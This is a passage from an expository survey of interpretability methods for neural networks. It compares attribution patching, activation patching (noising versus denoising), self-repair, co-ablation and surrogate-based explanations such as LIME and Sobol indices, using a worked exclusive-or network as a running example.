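The straight line is only one possible path. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which classifies methods of this kind, notes that the credits can depend on the path and aren't uniquely determined without further assumptions. If both inputs of the exclusive-or network rise together from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each gets a credit of 0. If x1 rises first and then x2, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets −1. The conductances of h1 and h2 are the same for both paths, but only because the output is a weighted sum of h1 and h2.

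To test conductance, Dhamdhere and colleagues used Inception, an image classifier with 5,484 filters (groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different places). For 100 images, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, removed each in turn and compared the fall in the output with the filter's conductance. The correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.49 for the earlier influence measure and 0.07 for the activations. On average, removing 3.7 of these filters was enough to change the network's answer.

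But the activation multiplied by its gradient did better, with a correlation of 0.92. Dhamdhere and colleagues discount this result because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a derivative, so the test favours measures based on a single gradient. They may be right, but the same objection makes conductance's correlation of 0.79 weaker evidence for conductance. In another test, they trained small classifiers on only the filters each measure ranked highest. With five filters, accuracy was 69% for conductance and 57% for activation times gradient, but this shows only that the class can be decoded from those filters.

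Shrikumar and colleagues tested whether the scores predict the effect of resetting many neurons at once. In a network that reads handwritten digits, they reset the 10% of neurons furthest from their baseline activations and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. Conductance was no more accurate than multiplying each neuron's gradient by its distance from the baseline. Conductance scores are guaranteed to sum to the change in the output only for a whole layer, not for a subset of its neurons.

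Shapley values for components also sum to the effect of the whole layer. For h1 and h2 at (1, 1), they are again 2 and −2 if a missing neuron counts as zero. In *Neuron Shapley* (2020), Ghorbani and Zou estimated these values for the filters of Inception and found that removing the 30 highest-scoring filters all but destroyed its accuracy. Exact values would require testing every possible group of filters, so they used sampling.

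### Deleting neurons from image classifiers

Ablation can also measure what a component contributes to a network's overall accuracy. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) deleted more and more neurons from image classifiers. Networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy after fewer deletions than networks trained on the correct labels.

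Morcos and colleagues also measured each neuron's class selectivity, or how much more active it is for one class of image than for the others. Many researchers were interested in selective neurons, such as one that responds mainly to cats, because they are easy to describe. But selectivity was a poor guide to how much accuracy the network lost without the neuron. Researchers who study only these neurons may therefore miss the ones that most affect accuracy.

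In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) later confirmed that a neuron's selectivity doesn't predict how much overall accuracy falls when the neuron is deleted. But they found that deleting a single neuron could badly damage accuracy on a few classes, and that selectivity helped predict this damage. With hundreds of classes, such damage barely changes overall accuracy.

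The exclusive-or network has the same pattern on a small scale. If an output above 0.5 counts as "yes", removing h2 lowers the overall accuracy by only a quarter, but the network now always fails when both inputs are on.

Deleting neurons from a finished network also can't show whether training needed them to be selective. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested this in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* by penalising selectivity during training. They greatly reduced it with little or no loss of accuracy, and in one network accuracy improved. So selective neurons can matter for some classes in the networks that have them, even though a network can be trained to do without them. If deleting a component has only a small effect, that is also ambiguous, because other components may compensate for its loss.

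### Estimating every patch from one backward pass

Activation patching needs a new run of the network for each component and each prompt. A single layer of Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, has 14,336 neurons in its MLP block, and the model has dozens of layers. In 2023 Nanda proposed a shortcut called *attribution patching*. If a component has activation a on one prompt and a + δ on the other, and M is the score someone reads from the output, the true change is

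Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a),

and attribution patching estimates it as

Δ̂ = ∇M · δ,

the gradient of M at a multiplied by the change in the activation. One backward pass gives the gradient for every component, so it gives every estimate too. Shrikumar and colleagues had already used almost the same formula in 2018 when they multiplied gradients by distances from a baseline.

The estimate assumes that M keeps changing at its initial rate. Suppose we treat the sum of the inputs in the exclusive-or network as a component, and patch it from 0.5, its value at (0.2, 0.3), to 1.5, its value at (0.8, 0.7). The gradient is 1 and δ is 1, so attribution patching predicts that the output will rise by 1. But the output is 0.5 both before and after the patch, because h2 switches on halfway and cancels the rise.

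In this example the error comes from neurons after the patched component. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that this is the main source of error in real language models. Some earlier corrections used only the curvature of the patched component's own function. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the component's own curvature made the estimates worse than leaving them uncorrected.

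The measure of error is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of all the true effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, it ran from 7% to 69%. It was lowest when a Gemma model had to give a later year than the one in the prompt, and highest when a Pythia model recalled facts.

Errors of this size can change which components researchers study. One attention head in GPT-2 has the seventh-largest effect on the task of choosing the right name, but attribution patching ranks it 27th because it underestimates the effect by a factor of 4.4. Researchers often estimate all the effects first and then check the largest ones by real patching, so someone who checked only the top 20 would miss this head.

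In October, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reported errors that sound much smaller. For neurons in three layers of Gemma-2-9B, the sizes of the errors in a layer added up to between 1.4% and 1.8% of the total size of the true effects, depending on the task. The estimates took about 0.3 seconds per layer, while patching every neuron took between 53 and 125 seconds.

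These percentages aren't comparable with the earlier ones, since they cover all the neurons in a layer rather than just the five most important components. Changing a single neuron also probably affects the network less than changing an attention head, and a straight-line estimate works best for small changes. Even a low total error can hide a few large errors. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error.

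Both papers suggest ways to find and correct the bad estimates. Zhang and Wang add a second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M and describes how the network's response curves. They also flag an estimate when this term is large relative to it. In a Pythia model, this method flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those were that far off.

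The correction usually reduced the error. For Llama-3.1-8B on the name task, the error fell from 20% to 8%, and dividing the change into five smaller steps brought it under 4%. For one Pythia model, though, the change was too large for a single correction, which raised the error from 22% to 47%. Five steps lowered it only to 18%. The method also assumes that the network's response is smooth, so it wouldn't help with the sum in the exclusive-or network. The response there consists of straight pieces, so the second derivative is zero on both sides of the corner.

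Zhang and colleagues instead patch a small sample of neurons directly and shift the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. They do this because the errors on a given prompt tend to have the same sign. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time checking the largest estimates. They also tried learning each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts and using it to correct the head's estimated average effect on new ones. This removed more than three-quarters of the error when models recalled facts, but increased one model's error by 52% on the name task.

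## What sensitivity scores miss when components interact

Even an exact sensitivity score can mislead when a component's effect depends on what the other components are doing. Suppose part of a network adds two components, M and B, and caps the result at 1:

y = min(1, M + B)

If M and B are both 1, setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. Someone who ablated one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. Each has a Shapley value of ½, because whichever is added first raises the output by 1, the other adds nothing, and the Shapley value averages over both orders. That is a reasonable way to share the credit, but M and B would also get ½ each if the output were ½M + ½B, where removing either one halves the output.

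### Two ways to patch and two different scores

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that activation patching has the same problem. Researchers can patch a component in two directions. In *noising*, they run the network on the original, or clean, input and give M the value it takes on a counterfactual input. The fall in the output is M's *natural indirect effect* (NIE). In *denoising*, they run the network on the counterfactual input and give M its clean value. The rise in the output is M's *pure indirect effect* (PIE). An *interaction* term (INT) separates the two:

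NIE = PIE + INT

In the worked case, let the counterfactual value of both components be 0. Giving M its clean value while B is 0 raises the output from 0 to 1, so PIE is 1. Setting M to 0 while B is 1 leaves the output at 1, so NIE is 0, and INT is −1. M alone is enough to produce the full output, but it isn't necessary when B is 1. With two components, the Shapley value is the average of PIE and NIE, so it hides the difference between them.

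The inputs of the exclusive-or network interact even more strongly. For x1 at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the counterfactual, PIE is 1 and NIE is −1, so INT is −2.

### Why transformers have interactions

In a transformer, every attention head and MLP adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. Every component M therefore has a bypass B, which carries information around it through earlier layers and the other heads in its own layer. After we patch M, B still carries information from the unpatched input, and later layers respond to the sum of the two, as in min(1, M + B). Choosing a different component doesn't avoid this.

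The interaction can still be small or zero. Let δ_M and δ_B be the changes in M and its bypass between the two inputs. If the later layers are smooth, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output. If the later layers are affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) over the relevant range, H̄ is zero. M then adds the same amount whatever the bypass carries. The function min(1, M + B) is affine until the sum reaches 1, so the interaction comes entirely from the bend. If M and B were 0.4 instead of 1, the sum would never reach the bend, and PIE and NIE would both be 0.4.

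Some benchmarks use Tracr, a tool that turns hand-written programs into transformers, because the resulting networks have known mechanisms. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interactions between components in 99 of 129 such networks. A method's success on these networks is therefore weak evidence that it can handle interactions in trained networks.

### Rankings that disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several language models by each score. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

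| Task | Counterfactual prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Choosing the right name | The two names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Choosing the right name | New names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Choosing the right name | New names, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
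| Giving a later year | The year in the prompt ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The sentence about Juana and Kristi is an example of the name task, which researchers call indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues earlier identified a circuit for this task made up of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Some heads in the circuit, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. Others detect that one name has appeared twice.

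Noising hides some of the name movers. Head L9H9 has the highest PIE, 2.58, measured as a change in the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, but its NIE is only 0.29. Head L9H6 falls from second place by PIE to 142nd of 144 by NIE, and its NIE of −0.47 makes it look harmful. Four backup heads that behave like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE.

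Denoising instead misses the heads that detect the repeated name. Head L5H5 has an NIE of 1.08, the second highest, but a PIE of 0.02. Restoring it alone does little because the heads it interacts with are still processing a prompt in which no name is repeated. Both scores are correct, but NIE measures how much the output depends on a head when the rest of the network works normally, whereas PIE measures how much the head can contribute alone.

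### When removing more does less damage

Interactions between groups of heads can be as large as the effects of the groups themselves. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated three sets of heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts for the name task:

| Heads ablated in GPT-2 small | Fall in the preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

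Ablating every head does less damage than ablating the circuit alone, and this held for 860 of the 1,000 pairs. While the circuit is intact, the other 118 heads help the model, and ablating them worsens the result by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them improves the result by 1.08. The effect of these heads depends on whether the circuit is intact, so a single score can't describe both cases.

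Removing the circuit and the other heads together does 2.52 less damage than the sum of the two separate removals. They are therefore not redundant, unlike M and B, where removing both does more damage than the separate removals would suggest.

### Self-repair

Ablating part of a language model often does less harm than one would expect, because later components compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the model's top answer. Some late MLPs that normally reduce the top answer's score also reduced it less. When the ablated layer was near the middle of the model, these two responses offset about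 70% of the loss.

This model learned such backups without dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Researchers had suspected that models learn backups because of dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text and found that the repair was incomplete and very uneven. On some words it overcompensated, so the prediction improved without the head. Part of the repair happens without any backup components, because the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size just before the output. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and scales up what is left. This rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution, although they warn that the figure is imprecise.

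They also describe repair by *anti-erasure*. Suppose a head adds x to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. Nothing has taken over the head's function, though the small drop makes it look as if another component has replaced 70% of its effect.

In October, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general works like this. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for just over half of the verdict. They then changed these neurons' activations in steps instead of deleting the neurons. The steps ran from the normal value (a dose of 1) through a neutral midpoint (0) to the value for the opposite verdict (−1). A backup that switches on after a failure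 should do nothing at first and then respond, while a component that always opposes the neurons should respond in proportion to the dose, which gives a straight line.

Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these worked against the neurons. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at doses in between fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for one simple task. It is weaker evidence against backups, because a component that normally contributes nothing could also start contributing in proportion to the loss.

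Repair also occurs when no component is deleted. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that other components in Pythia-410M compensated for attention heads that still worked but had their weights rounded to 4-bit numbers.

When a head is ablated, the output falls by less than the head was contributing, whether later components take over its function or merely stop opposing it. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the answer should be attributed to the layer that normally produces it or to the layers that compensate when that layer is removed. A sensitivity score can't settle this, because both accounts fit the same measurements.

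### Information spread over many neurons

Sometimes no single component stands for anything. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) compares this with the way computers store a letter as eight bits. Changing the last bit turns "b" into "c" and "d" into "e", so the bit matters for every letter without standing for any of them.

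Their method, Activation Spectroscopy, treats each neuron in a layer as −1 when it is off and +1 when it is on. It then writes the output as a sum over sets of neurons:

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) · Π xᵢ

The coefficient f̂(S) measures how closely the output follows the product of the values of the neurons in the set S. We can compute the same kind of coefficient for the inputs of the exclusive-or network. For the four combinations of off and on inputs, with −1 for off and +1 for on, its output is ½ − ½·x1·x2. The coefficients of x1 and x2 alone are zero, while the coefficient of their product is −½.

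A layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ sets of neurons, so the method discards whole families of sets whose coefficients are too small to matter. It also uses only activation patterns that the network produces, and leaves out neurons that add nothing to what simpler sets explain.

Reing and colleagues tested their method on a logical function of four variables. The largest coefficient, ⅝, was for a pair of variables, while each variable alone had ⅛. They used the coefficients to calculate each variable's influence, which is how often flipping it changes the output. Without noise, the method recovered the influences exactly. Eight other methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, did not. But the test favours their method, because those eight weren't designed to measure influence. Treating neurons as on or off could also lose information in networks that use intermediate values.

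### Are single scores good enough?

Rushing and Nanda partly defend single scores. Researchers looking for a circuit only need to separate important heads from unimportant ones, and a few heads matter far more than the rest, so a head that loses a third of its measured effect to self-repair will usually still stand out.

This is reasonable for average effects over ordinary text, but researchers often look for circuits on narrow tasks, where Rushing and Nanda concede that repair can be complete. On the name task, the second-strongest name mover ranked 142nd by NIE, so keeping only the highest-scoring heads would have left it out.

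### Measuring groups

If single ablations miss joint effects, researchers can ablate groups of components. Removing M and B together shows that the output needs at least one of them. But the number of possible groups makes this difficult. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about 2 × 10⁴³ groups of any size.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) reduce the work by starting from a group of heads already considered important. They measure the effect of removing each remaining head, once with the group present and once with it gone, and rank the heads by how much that effect grows. For the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small, this takes 284 runs per prompt.

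They also prove that scores from the intact network can't always identify a backup. The worked case shows why if we add a component D, also equal to 1, that the output ignores. While M is 1, removing either B or D changes nothing, and the derivatives for both are zero. Once M is gone, removing B lowers the output by 1, but removing D still has no effect.

On the name task, removing the three name movers lowered the model's preference for the right name from 2.57 to only 2.29. When they were removed, eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had identified roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each separately. The new ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact network.

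The method depends on choosing the right group to remove. When Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the 94% fell to 40%, which is worse than guessing. The ranking agreed with direct measurements of repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of mechanism, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

It is also unclear which heads are really backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups most like name movers had about the same effect with or without the name movers. A different head, L10H2, became much more important without them, its NIE rising from 0.05 to 0.31. Gong and colleagues set heads to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues copied in activations from another prompt, which may explain some of the disagreement.

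Another approach is to build up a group one head at a time. A search based only on the damage from each removal would never pick M or B, because removing either one alone does nothing. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) therefore also score how well patching a group reproduces the effect they want to explain. Patching M alone restores the full output in the worked case, so a search using this score would find M. But as Li and colleagues acknowledge, a successful patch doesn't show that the chosen heads are sufficient alone, since the rest of the network is still running.

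### Reporting the interaction or avoiding it

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction (INT) as a finding in its own right. For a single component, this takes four runs of the network on each pair of prompts, which is much less compute than searching through groups. In GPT-2 small, the results differ by type of head. INT is negative for the name movers and most of the backups that resemble them. It is positive for the heads that detect a repeated name, whose PIE is near zero, and for two heads that favour the wrong name, whose PIE is negative.

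A single INT doesn't identify the other components involved, though. The repeated-name detectors and the two harmful heads all have positive INTs, but ablating an S-inhibition head affects them in opposite ways, making the detectors less useful and the harmful heads less harmful. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret these patterns because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what most of the heads do. In a less familiar network, researchers could tell from the same numbers that components depend on each other, but not how.

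Researchers can also make the interaction smaller by choosing a counterfactual closer to the original input. This makes the two rankings agree, but it can hide the mechanism. In the worked case, if the counterfactual values are 0.9 instead of 0, the output is 1 in all four runs, so PIE, NIE and INT are all zero and there is no sign that M and B affect the output.

The same thing happens in GPT-2 small. Swapping the two names raises the rank correlation from 0.509 to 0.919, but the counterfactual prompt still repeats one name, so four heads that help detect repetition drop out of the top 26. One of them, L5H5, ranked second with the other counterfactual. Close counterfactuals work well for studying one specific difference between two prompts, but they miss anything the task depends on that both prompts share.

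### Knowing that a component matters and knowing what it computes

Even if researchers could measure every interaction exactly, and so knew the output for every combination of components they might remove, they might still not know what any component computes. For example, M and B might both recognise cats, or M might recognise whiskers and B tails, and their scores would be the same in either case.

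Li and colleagues' results show this gap in a real model. They gave Pythia-410M prompts made of repeated symbols, measured how the proportions of two symbols affected the model's preference between "yes" and "no", and used these measurements to choose eight heads. Ablating these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on a different task, judging which of two claims more written reports supported. Ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points. The chosen heads matter for both tasks, but the ablations don't show whether they count evidence, compare totals or simply favour one answer.

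Interactions can still help test an idea about what a component computes. Head L10H7 in GPT-2 small has an NIE of −1.25 on the name task, which could mean that it promotes the wrong name or that it suppresses whichever name the model is about to give. McDougall and colleagues found that one head in this model does the latter. Ablating the name movers weakens the model's preference for the right name, so the harm should shrink only if the head suppresses the leading name. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated them, the head's NIE rose to 0.27, so it now helped slightly. This favours suppression, but the experiment is informative only because someone had already proposed what the head might be computing.

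## Whether the two routes are really different

Attribution patching measures a network's sensitivity, but its linear estimates also amount to a simple approximation of the network. Some researchers think interpretability methods in general do both, so the two routes are not really different. Their case is strong for methods that score a network's inputs but weaker for experiments on its components.

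### One objective behind eight methods

The most detailed argument comes from Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. They study eight popular methods with very different origins, including LIME, plain gradients and occlusion, which removes one feature at a time. They show that each method solves the same problem:

minimise E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)] over all g in G

Here f is the network, x₀ is the input whose output needs explaining, and ξ is a random change to that input. The loss ℓ measures how much f and a simpler function g disagree after the change. In all eight methods G is the set of linear functions, and the explanation consists of the slopes of the best one. The methods differ only in how they change the input and what the linear function has to match:

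| Method | Change to the input | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Switch features off at random, with more weight on versions close to the original | The output |
| KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values | Switch features off at random, with weights taken from the Shapley formula | The output |
| Occlusion | Switch off one feature at a time | The fall in the output |
| C-LIME | Add random noise | The output |
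| SmoothGrad | Add random noise | The gradient |
| Plain gradient | Add noise that shrinks towards nothing | The gradient |
| Integrated gradients | Scale the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1 | The gradient times the input |
| Gradient times input | Scale the whole input by a factor close to 1 | The gradient times the input |

The derivation for gradients is short. Suppose the loss is the squared distance between the network's gradient at the changed input and the slopes w of the linear function:

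E‖∇f(x₀ + ξ) − w‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives −2·E[∇f(x₀ + ξ) − w] = 0, so

w = E[∇f(x₀ + ξ)].

This is the average gradient around the input, which SmoothGrad calculates. As the noise shrinks, the average approaches ∇f(x₀), the plain gradient. In the exclusive-or network at (0.2, 0.3), noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives slopes of almost exactly 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the slopes fall to 0.28, because the noise often pushes the sum of the inputs above 1, where the gradient is (−1, −1), or below 0, where it is zero.

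Let Δᵢ be the fall in the output when occlusion switches off feature i. The linear function has one slope wᵢ for each feature, so minimising (Δᵢ − wᵢ)² gives wᵢ = Δᵢ. The fit is always perfect because there are as many slopes as measurements.

This result is correct, but it uses "approximation" loosely. At (1, 1), switching off either input raises the output from 0 to 1, so both slopes are −1. Read as a linear model of the network, these slopes give −1 when only x1 is on, but the network gives 1. Han and colleagues require f and g to agree at every changed input when the loss is zero, and occlusion doesn't meet this requirement. Its slopes become a real approximation only when someone uses them to predict something new, such as the effect of switching off both inputs. The slopes imply a rise of 2, but the output doesn't change.

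Han and colleagues also tested their equivalences on a network that predicts life expectancy from data about countries. They explained its predictions for 100 test inputs using both standard software and their own fitting procedure. The two gave very similar explanations for the seven methods they compared.

The shared objective also helps explain why methods disagree. Han and colleagues argue that a good method should recover the weights of a linear model, since a perfect approximation exists in that case. On continuous inputs, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do this, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by its input. For the function 3x at x = 2, the gradient is 3 and occlusion gives 6. The 6 correctly measures how much the input adds compared with an input of zero, although Han and colleagues count this result against occlusion.

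Benchmarks that alter input features have the same problem, because the choice of how to alter them partly decides which method wins. Han and colleagues altered the features that each method ranked as least important, and scored a method higher the less the prediction changed. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when they set the features to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when they added noise.

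### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues use the shared objective to prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let

d(f, G) = min over g of max over x of the loss between f and g at x.

The quantity d(f, G) is the smallest worst-case error that any function in G can achieve over all inputs. By the theorem, however well an explanation fits the network in one neighbourhood of x₀, its largest error in some other neighbourhood of x₀ is at least d(f, G).

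The proof constructs the bad neighbourhood from the input where the explanation's error is largest. That error is at least d(f, G), because even the best function in G has a worst-case error that large. The new neighbourhood is the straight line segment from x₀ to that input.

Suppose G contains only linear functions and the loss is the absolute difference. For the exclusive-or network over the square, d(f, G) is 0.5, which the constant function 0.5 achieves. The gradient at (0.2, 0.3) gives the linear function y = x1 + x2, which is exact near that point but equals 2 at (1, 1), where the network outputs 0. If the neighbourhood is the line from (0.2, 0.3) to (1, 1), this explanation has an error of 2.

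The theorem is less surprising than its name suggests, because the new neighbourhood can extend as far from x₀ as the proof requires. If the network is linear, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any error. But it does show that an explanation can only be called the best for a chosen neighbourhood.

It also shows that the equivalence depends on how people use a gradient. The model y = x1 + x2 is wrong at (1, 1), but it is still true that the output rises at a rate of 1 at (0.2, 0.3). The theorem is an argument only against treating that measurement as a model of other inputs.

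### Sobol indices and the best additive surrogate

For global explanations, the link is an equation. Hoeffding's decomposition, the basis of Sobol indices, splits a function of two inputs into four terms:

y = f₀ + f₁(x1) + f₂(x2) + f₁₂(x1, x2)

The first term, f₀, is the average output. The term f₁(x1) is the average output for a given x1, minus f₀, and f₂(x2) is defined the same way for x2. The interaction term f₁₂ is what remains after subtracting these three terms from y. If the inputs are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of y.

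Now suppose someone wants the best *additive* surrogate, which is a sum of separate functions of x1 and x2. It can't reproduce any of f₁₂, because f₁₂ averages to zero for every value of x1 and for every value of x2. The best it can do is to copy the other three terms, so

R² = [Var(f₁) + Var(f₂)] / Var(y) = S₁ + S₂.

The fidelity of the best additive surrogate is therefore the sum of the first-order Sobol indices. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proves this for any number of independent inputs. Its surrogate adds up the network's partial dependence curves, each of which shows the average output as one input varies. *Additive models in high dimensions* gives a more general result for surrogates that can include interactions up to a chosen size.

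| Inputs to the exclusive-or network | S₁ + S₂, and R² of the best additive surrogate | Total index of each input |
|---|---|---|
| Four corners, equally likely | 0 | 1 |
| Every point in the square, equally likely | 0.2 | 0.9 |

At the corners, the best additive surrogate is the constant 0.5, and all the variance comes from the interaction. Over the whole square, the best additive surrogate is ⅓ + x1(1 − x1) + x2(1 − x2), which equals ⅓ at all four corners and so doesn't capture exclusive or at all. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) notes that a large gap between an input's first-order and total indices indicates strong interactions. At the corners, this gap is as large as possible.

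*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* reaches a conclusion similar to Rudin's argument against surrogates. Someone who sees only the partial dependence curves loses 1 − R² of the network's variance, as much as if they had replaced the network with an additive model. The difference is that the network, if kept, can still use the interactions to make predictions.

Total indices have a similar interpretation. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *An approximation theoretic perspective of the Sobol' indices with dependent variables*, prove that the total index of an input is the error, relative to the variance of the output, of the best possible approximation that doesn't use that input. At the corners, x1 has a total index of 1, so no surrogate that ignores x1 can do better than a constant.

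Holding an input fixed also produces a surrogate that ignores that input, and Hart and Gremaud prove that the surrogate's relative error can't be below the input's total index. If we hold x1 at 0 in the exclusive-or network, the output is x2, which is wrong at two of the four corners. The mean squared error is therefore 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the relative error is 2. If we hold x1 at its average of 0.5, the output is always 0.5 and the relative error is 1, the smallest possible. Ablating an input therefore creates an approximation even when that isn't the goal, and a poorly chosen replacement value can double the smallest possible error.

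The formula for R² fails when the inputs depend on each other, as the hidden neurons of the exclusive-or network do. At the corners, the first-order indices of h1 and h2 add up to 1.33, but R² cannot exceed 1. The best additive surrogate in h1 and h2 is the network's own output formula, h1 − 2·h2, which has an R² of exactly 1.

*Estimating Shapley Effects in Big-Data Emulation and Regression Settings* (2023) reports that with dependent inputs, the first-order indices can add up to more than the whole variance and the total indices to less. Both happen here, since the total indices of h1 and h2 are 0.67 and 0. *InstaSHAP* (2025) adds the more general caution that when features are correlated, additive models can represent functions that the first-order terms of the decomposition can't. Hart and Gremaud's result about total indices still holds in these cases, but it concerns what the best surrogate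 could do without a component, which may differ greatly from what the network does without it.

### Every explanation as a surrogate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the broadest claim of this kind. It treats every explanation as a surrogate that answers questions, or queries, about a network. A query can be about ordinary outputs, or about what would happen if someone changed an activation. To define an interpretability task, researchers choose a distribution μ of queries, a class of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then

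L(e) = E[D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)],

where q is a random query from μ. Methods that look unrelated turn out to be special cases:

| Method | Queries | Admissible explanations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Which property goes with these activations? | Linear classifiers | Mistakes in classification |
| Circuit | What does the network output? | The network with everything outside the circuit ablated | Difference between the two distributions of outputs |
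| Causal abstraction | What is the output after an interchange intervention? | Ways to match an algorithm's variables to groups of neurons | Share of wrong predictions |

The last error is 1 minus the interchange-intervention accuracy.

This framework is useful because researchers usually make these three choices without stating them. But almost any explanation that could be wrong about something should fit it, so two methods can both fit and still be different. For example, a map and a photograph both answer questions about a city with some error, but they are made in different ways.

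The framework also covers a single patch. If the only query is "what is the output at (1, 1) with h2 set to zero?", the explanation is the number 2 and its error is zero. This involves no approximation, because the patch measures the answer directly. Approximation begins when someone uses measured answers to answer other queries.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a unified view of the two routes, but even on that view they tend to go wrong in different ways. With probes and feature scores, many explanations tend to fit the same data, so the paper suggests admitting fewer kinds of explanation. It suggests more varied interventions for ablations and circuits, where the main trouble is that several parts of the network can each be enough to produce a behaviour.

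Scholbeck and colleagues merge the routes in the opposite direction, arguing that interpretability is a form of sensitivity analysis. They count LIME as a sensitivity method because its results describe how features influence predictions. They even treat the splits in a decision tree as sensitivity analysis, because each split shows how the average target value changes between two groups of inputs.

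But their account of engineering practice suggests that fitting a surrogate and measuring sensitivity are still separate steps. When a physical model is slow to run, engineers often fit a faster surrogate, called an emulator, and calculate the sensitivity indices from that. They then have to allow for the emulator's own error, which they would avoid by measuring sensitivity directly on the physical model.

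### What a surrogate can get wrong

The main argument for keeping the distinction is that a patch is an exact measurement, while a surrogate is a prediction. Setting h2 to zero at (1, 1) gives 2, and no later experiment can change that result unless the experimenter made a mistake. A surrogate fitted at the corners also gives a prediction for (0.5, 0.5), which may be wrong.

One valid objection is that researchers aren't interested in the effect of a single patch. They average the effects over many prompts and expect the average to hold for new ones, so their result depends on which prompts they chose, as a surrogate's fidelity does. The distinction is therefore between reporting a measurement and predicting an unmeasured case, and a single study can do both.

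The two routes also fail differently. A surrogate can fit the network poorly, but comparing their outputs exposes the error, and a more flexible surrogate can often reduce it. A sensitivity score can mislead because the counterfactual was badly chosen, and more measurements of the same kind won't help. For example, when y = min(1, M + B) and M and B are both 1, ablating M alone leaves y unchanged.

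Surrogates can also use bad counterfactuals. LIME has to choose what to put in place of a missing feature, so its slopes can reflect both a bad counterfactual and a poor approximation of the model.

Sensitivity analysis can also examine parts of the network that a surrogate fitted to outputs lacks, such as h2 in the exclusive-or network. A program that uses the distance formula, with 0 for negative sums, has no h2, but it matches that network on every input, so all eight of Han and colleagues' methods give the two programs the same explanation.

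Han and colleagues limit their theory in much the same way. They exclude methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit back through a network by modified rules, because these methods can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. Ablating a neuron can also give different results for two such networks, which is an advantage when the goal is to understand the neuron itself.

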